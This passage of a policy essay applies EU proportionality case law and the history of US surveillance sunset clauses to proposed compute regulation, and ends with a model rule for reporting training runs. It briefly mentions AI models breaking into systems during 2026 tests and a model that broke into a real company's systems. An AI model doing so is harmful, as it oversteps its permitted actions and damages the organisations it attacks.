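The Act lists dealing with common-law nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, so a night-time noise limit at the nearest homes should pass if there is evidence that cooling fans are keeping people awake. A common-law nuisance is generally a substantial and unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land. An agency that wanted to reduce noise further would need a different compelling interest, and a limit so low that no data centre could meet it would look like a ban. Virginia's bill would avoid much of this argument at the local level, because it leaves towns' ordinary powers over noise and zoning unchanged.

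## Proportionality, scope limits and expiry dates compared across the cases

Montana's test demands a compelling interest before a government restricts computing, however small the restriction. European judges use a more graduated test called proportionality, under which a government needs stronger reasons the more deeply a measure intrudes on people's rights. The test has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure pursues a goal that the law recognises, such as public security.
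2. Suitability: it helps to achieve that goal.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the goal as well.
4. Balance: the gain is worth the harm to people's rights.

A measure has to pass all four. In EU law, the test rests on Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012), which adds two conditions that involve no weighing. A limit on a right must be "provided for by law", and it must respect the "essence" of the right, a core that no goal can override.

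The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. No American court would use it to judge the Chip Security Act or the Sanders–Casar bill, but the four steps still provide a way to compare very different measures.

### How blanket retention of phone records failed

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered records much like those a compute regulator would want. A 2006 directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. It did not allow them to retain the content of messages. Each country chose a retention period between 6 and 24 months, and the police could ask for the data. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the directive.

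The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records would help. When the challengers pointed out that criminals could communicate anonymously, the Court replied that this made the measure less effective but not unsuitable. By the same reasoning, a duty to report training runs would not be unsuitable merely because some developers could hide theirs.

The directive failed on necessity, for several reasons:

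- It covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to crime, however remote, and people such as lawyers whose communications are confidential.
- It set no objective criteria for police access and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests first.
- It gave no criteria for choosing a period between 6 and 24 months.
- It let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data, did not ensure that they destroyed it afterwards, and allowed them to store it outside the EU.

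The Court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not permit access to the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to content does violate that essence. The distinction between usage records and content therefore matters in Europe too, but European law protects usage records much better than the American third-party doctrine does. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court reasoned that such records, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle.

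### The narrower forms that survived

European governments kept pursuing data retention, and later cases established what they could still do. The table is based on *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament.

| Ruling | Data | What a government may do |
|---|---|---|
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Traffic and location records | Order targeted retention to fight serious crime, with limits on the data, the means of communication, the people and the period |
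| *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018) | Names and addresses | Obtain them to investigate ordinary crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020) | Everyone's traffic and location records | Order retention for a limited time against a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, subject to independent review |
| *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) | Everyone's IP addresses | Order retention to fight ordinary crime, if nobody can combine the addresses with other data to build a picture of someone's private life |

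These rulings depend mainly on the fourth step, balance. The more the data reveals, the more serious the threat has to be. Authorities may use retained traffic and location records only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one.

The 2020 ruling matters most for AI. A government that considered advanced AI a threat to national security could argue, by analogy, for keeping usage records on every cloud customer. A foreseeable threat is enough, and the government could cite the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026. But it would have to show that the threat was genuine, limit the period, and let a court or independent body review the order. Proportionality therefore does not rule out blanket records of computing, but it makes them hard to keep permanently.

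The Court may soon relax its position further. In September 2026 one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave a non-binding opinion on a Belgian retention law from 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention of all traffic and location records if governments kept the categories strictly apart and retained no more than necessary. But he thought the Belgian law went too far, partly because it didn't require this separation and let companies decide which data to keep.

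Belgium also shows how a scope limit can have little practical effect. Its courts annulled two earlier data-retention laws, so the 2022 law limited some retention to particular areas. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for digital-rights groups that oppose such retention, object in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that the government's criteria for choosing those areas cover almost the whole country. Any numerical criterion carries this risk, including a compute threshold, which could look targeted and still cover nearly everyone if legislators set it low enough.

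### Five compute measures under the four steps

| Measure | Aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Learn who is building the most capable models | Good, though some efficient models escape | No lighter duty gives the same facts in time | A few companies disclose a few facts | Passes, even if the danger is moderate |
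| Identity check on every cloud customer | Find hackers and hidden foreign training runs | Fair, since users can turn to false identities or foreign providers | Fails for AI training, where only the largest customers matter | Millions of people give details so that officials can find a handful | Fails as an AI rule; a check on the largest customers passes |
| Location check on exported AI chips | Enforce export limits | Good against smuggling, useless against remote rental | Passes if exporters may use audits instead | A data centre's location reveals little about any person | Passes for data centres, fails for home computers |
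| Routine inspection of customers' content | Find dangerous models | Fair, since users can encrypt their work | Fails, because usage records can narrow the search first | General access violates the essence of privacy | Fails, however large the danger |
| Cap on ownership at 16 H100-equivalents | Prevent an irreversible catastrophe | Depends on other countries and on limits to research | Depends on whether reports and training limits would be enough | Depends on how likely the catastrophe is | Depends on the size of the danger |

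The training report easily passes the proportionality test, because a government relying on the reports developers already publish under California's law could learn about a model late. Those reports appear only when a company releases a model, and by then the company may have been using it internally for months.

The identity check in the 2024 draft of the cloud rule was meant to identify both hackers and customers training frontier models, and these purposes call for very different thresholds. Someone training a frontier model has to rent an enormous number of chips, so a check on customers who spend at least, say, $10 million a year would find every such customer. It would miss nearly all hackers, because a hacker needs only one cheap server. Hacking, though the lesser danger, is therefore the better reason for checking everyone. *Ministerio Fiscal* suggests that European judges might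 accept a universal check of names and addresses for that purpose. They would have more doubts about the draft's demand for payment details and IP addresses, which reveal more about a customer. A government that wants to check everyone should have to justify the check as a measure against hacking and show that it is effective.

Whether location checks are proportionate depends on whose location a chip reveals. The judgement also assumes that the export limits are justified, which depends more on relations with China than on how dangerous AI is. If Congress extended the checks to gaming cards, they would track people instead of data centres, and the government would have to show why counting large clusters was not enough.

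Only routine inspection of content fails the proportionality test outright. A regulator that examines one frontier developer's model, with a judge's approval and a stated reason, intrudes on that company but not on its customers. Whether this is proportionate depends on the danger. It would be excessive for a model that writes advertising copy, but easy to defend for one that had broken into a real company's systems.

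The cap on ownership is the only measure in the table for which the result at almost every step depends on how serious the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each spend $1 million a year on training reports. The reports are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. If a cap cost the world $100 billion a year in lost computing, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point to be worth its cost. Someone who thinks such a disaster is practically impossible will reject the cap, but could still accept the reports as protection against smaller accidents.

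This arithmetic leaves out the value of liberty, and it breaks down for human extinction. Any value placed on avoiding extinction is so high that a tiny reduction in its probability would justify the cap, and almost any other measure. Balancing harms against benefits then no longer restrains the government, but the suitability and necessity tests still do, as does the rule protecting the essence of rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court held that fighting serious crime, "however fundamental it may be", did not by itself make blanket data retention necessary.

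A government proposing a cap would therefore have to show that the cap would work and that milder rules would not. Outsiders can examine those claims much more easily than an estimate of extinction risk. The claims depend on whether a cap in one country would slow anyone else, whether officials could find clusters just above the limit, and whether banning large training runs without limiting ownership would gain nearly as much time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months counts against an American-only cap, even for someone who shares the institute's view of the danger.

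### Which scope limits hold as hardware improves

Depending on what a rule limits, its threshold may come to cover ordinary people even if no one changes the rule.

Limiting a rule by type of actor best keeps it from spreading to more people as computers get faster. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York will not reach a household, however fast its computer becomes. Inflation lowers the real value of that threshold, but at 3 percent a year, halving it takes more than 20 years. However, the test misses a start-up that has no sales but trains a frontier model with money from rich investors. A test based on spending would cover that company and still exclude households.

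Limits by hardware class are less dependable. The Chip Security Act's exclusion of consumer chips protects even a much faster gaming card, but only as long as manufacturers market it for games and officials accept that label. Exempting consumer devices also gives companies a reason to build clusters from them. A legislature could prevent this by exempting the computers in a person's home rather than a type of chip wherever it is.

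Another way to protect home computers is to index the threshold to their speed. Today's best gaming card would take about 40,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a law could keep that time constant for new cards by raising the threshold as they get faster. If cards became 1.3 times as fast every year, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP after ten years.

The drawback of this protection is that better algorithms would steadily weaken the rule. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year while the threshold rose 1.3-fold a year, then after five years a developer just below the threshold could do what would take about 900 times today's threshold with today's algorithms (3.9^5). That is tolerable for a reporting requirement meant to identify the leading companies, but not for a ban on a given ability.

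One compromise is to index only a floor below which officials may not lower the threshold. With a floor of 10,000 card-years, now 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, officials could cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to a quarter. If they cut it to a third each year to keep up with improving algorithms, it would reach the rising floor in about a year. To go lower, legislators would have to vote openly to regulate smaller machines.

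Limits on data types restrict how intrusive a rule can become, but not how many people it covers. A rule that lets officials see chip-hours but not code still lets the government collect the chip-hours of more and more people. The 2006 directive excluded content and still covered nearly every European. A limit on data types therefore has to accompany a limit on who is covered.

Limits by purpose have the worst record. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the law required the records to be "relevant" to such an investigation. That year the secret court that oversees these orders accepted that practically all Americans' phone records were relevant, because a terrorist's contacts might be among them. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden,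 a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked one of the orders.

Officials and judges had secretly reinterpreted the word "relevant" while the text stayed the same. The meaning of "catastrophic risk" could expand in the same way, because almost any capable model might contribute to a catastrophe. A purpose limit is more effective if its interpretation has to be public and a judge hears arguments from both sides.

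### What happened when surveillance powers expired

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of compute rules could offer one in exchange for new powers, a bargain US lawmakers have tried repeatedly in surveillance law.

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it seven times, sometimes for a few weeks and sometimes for years, until June 2015. Four of those extensions came after the secret reinterpretation and before the public knew about it, so most people following the debate could not know how the government interpreted the section. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The section lapsed for about a day at the start of June, and Congress then restored it in a law that ended the bulk programme and required the government to name a specific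 person, account or similar target.

Congress extended the section once more, then let it lapse in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a text. Congress has apparently never restored it, although investigations that began earlier could continue under the old rules. The FBI went back to a much narrower power to obtain records from businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms. The lapse was easier to accept because the NSA had already shut down the phone-record programme that replaced bulk collection.

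Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more valuable to the government. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. This 2008 provision lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

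Renewals have both tightened and widened the power. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* credits the 2024 renewal with more than 50 reforms. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number could be much higher. She also objected that the 2024 renewal let the government compel help from a far wider range of companies.

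That renewal expired in April 2026. House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year extension and then the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, but both failed. Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports. On 30 April the Senate declined to take up a three-year House bill, and the two chambers agreed on another short extension, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a further extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

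McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, welcomed the lapse on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, but the collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. Companies could challenge their orders, but the court held in 2008 that orders issued under an earlier law remained in force after that law expired. In June, two Senate committee chairs also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

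By November, the heads of the intelligence agencies were asking Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-month. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that using the defence bill would avoid a proper debate. Congress has used this route before. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) lists an earlier defence act among the laws that amended these powers. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that opponents of a quick renewal hope to win a warrant requirement, and that Senator Ron Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

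The two sections had reached 18 expiry dates by the summer of 2026, counting short extensions. Congress extended them at 15 of these, including one in 2024 when the vote ran just past midnight. Of the three lapses, one lasted about a day, one seems to be permanent, and the third had not yet stopped any collection by December. Two American powers are too few to establish a general rate of renewal, but other countries offer similar examples. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 stayed in force in successive versions until Parliament replaced it with a permanent law in 2000. In the EU, a temporary law that let online services scan messages for images of child sexual abuse lapsed in 2026, and the governments approved its revival in July, as EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports.

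A sunset clause is therefore a poor guarantee that a power will end, and is more useful as a deadline that gives critics leverage. The strongest example is 2015, when critics had a leaked document, a court ruling and an expiry date within two years of one another. Earlier deadlines had achieved little without a leak.

Compute rules may follow a different pattern. Intelligence agencies press for surveillance powers to continue because they use them every day. The companies that must comply with a duty to report training runs are its most determined opponents, and they have money for lobbyists. Such a rule could easily lapse, even if it was working well, because nobody with influence defended it. A rule that gave agencies a live view of data centres, such as the AI 2040 plan's network taps, would be much more like section 702.

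### A model reporting rule

A legislature that wanted a proportionate rule with a limited scope and an expiry date could write it roughly as follows:

1. A company must report a training run if the run will use more than 10^26 FLOP and the company, with its affiliates, spends over $20 million a year on computing.
2. Within 30 days of starting, the company must give its name, the expected total in FLOP, the dates and the data centre. When the run ends, it must add a summary of its safety tests.
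3. The regulator may not demand training data, code, prompts or model parameters. An official who needs them must first persuade a judge that this company's model poses a specific danger.
4. Nobody has to report a computer at home. Only the legislature may change the threshold, and never to less than 10,000 times what the fastest consumer graphics card can compute in a year.
5. The regulator may use the reports only to assess catastrophic risks from AI. Any other agency needs a judge's order, and the order becomes public within a year. The regulator must delete each report after three years.
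6. The rule ends after four years. Six months earlier, an independent auditor must publish a review of what the reports achieved. The legislature may renew the rule by a separate recorded vote, with at most one extension of 60 days. If the rule lapses, every duty and open request under it ends that day, and the regulator must delete the reports within 90 days.
7. Each year the regulator must publish the number of reports, the spending of the smallest company that filed one, and the number of requests for more information, judges' orders and disclosures to other agencies.

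The first three clauses keep the burden in proportion to the danger. They apply only to companies that could plausibly build a frontier model, and they require a judge's approval before anyone looks at content. The spending test also protects smaller organisations as training gets cheaper. If computing prices keep falling at recent rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost less than $20 million from about 2029, and a university that did one such run a year would be exempt.

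On the same trend, the floor in the fourth clause would pass 10^26 FLOP after about five years, soon after the first renewal. The threshold would then have to rise, unless the legislature repealed the floor. The sixth clause ends pending requests when the rule ends, so that the regulator could not keep collecting information the way the agencies did after section 702 lapsed.

As with Montana's Act, a later legislature could repeal any of these clauses, including the separate vote and the floor. But they make attempts to widen the rule easier to notice, because anyone who wanted to do so would have to remove them in public.

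| Limit | How it could fail | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a measure of danger | Developers reach dangerous abilities with much less training compute | Models from companies that never filed a report match those of companies that did in public safety tests |
| Spending test | A company moves its computing to a partner, or accepts free computing from an investor | Several capable developers report spending just under $20 million |
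| Ban on demanding content | Officials ask for code informally, and companies agree in order to stay on good terms | Requests for more information grow much faster than the number of reports |
| Exemption for home computers | Officials narrow the meaning of "consumer graphics card" so that the floor drops | The card they use for the calculation is slower than cards on sale to gamers |
| Purpose limit | Officials stretch "catastrophic risk" to cover ordinary crime, tax or immigration | Other agencies obtain more reports, or a judge's order stays secret beyond a year |
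| Deletion | The regulator copies reports into another database before deleting them | An auditor finds old reports there, or an agency cites one that should no longer exist |
| Expiry date | Legislators renew the rule inside a budget or defence bill, or by repeated short extensions | A second extension, or a renewal without the auditor's review |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Companies might report spending just under $20 million because they actually cut spending to avoid the paperwork, which would be a flaw in the rule but not fraud. Follow-up requests could rise because models had become more dangerous, and the auditor would need to read a sample of the requests to find out.

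The signs are also reliable only if the figures are accurate. The FBI's published search counts are useful only if it recorded its searches, and Goitein complains that it did not always do so. A regulator that misused the reports would have the same reason to keep poor records. The auditor should therefore have direct access to the regulator's computer logs, and companies should be free to publish the number of requests they receive.

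A secret reinterpretation of the purpose limit would be the hardest failure to detect, because the text, the threshold and the number of reports could all stay the same. The public learned how section 215 had been reinterpreted only through an illegal leak. The publication requirement in the fifth clause guards against this only if judges cannot waive it for national security, and a government that believed AI could cause a catastrophe would probably ask for that exception first.
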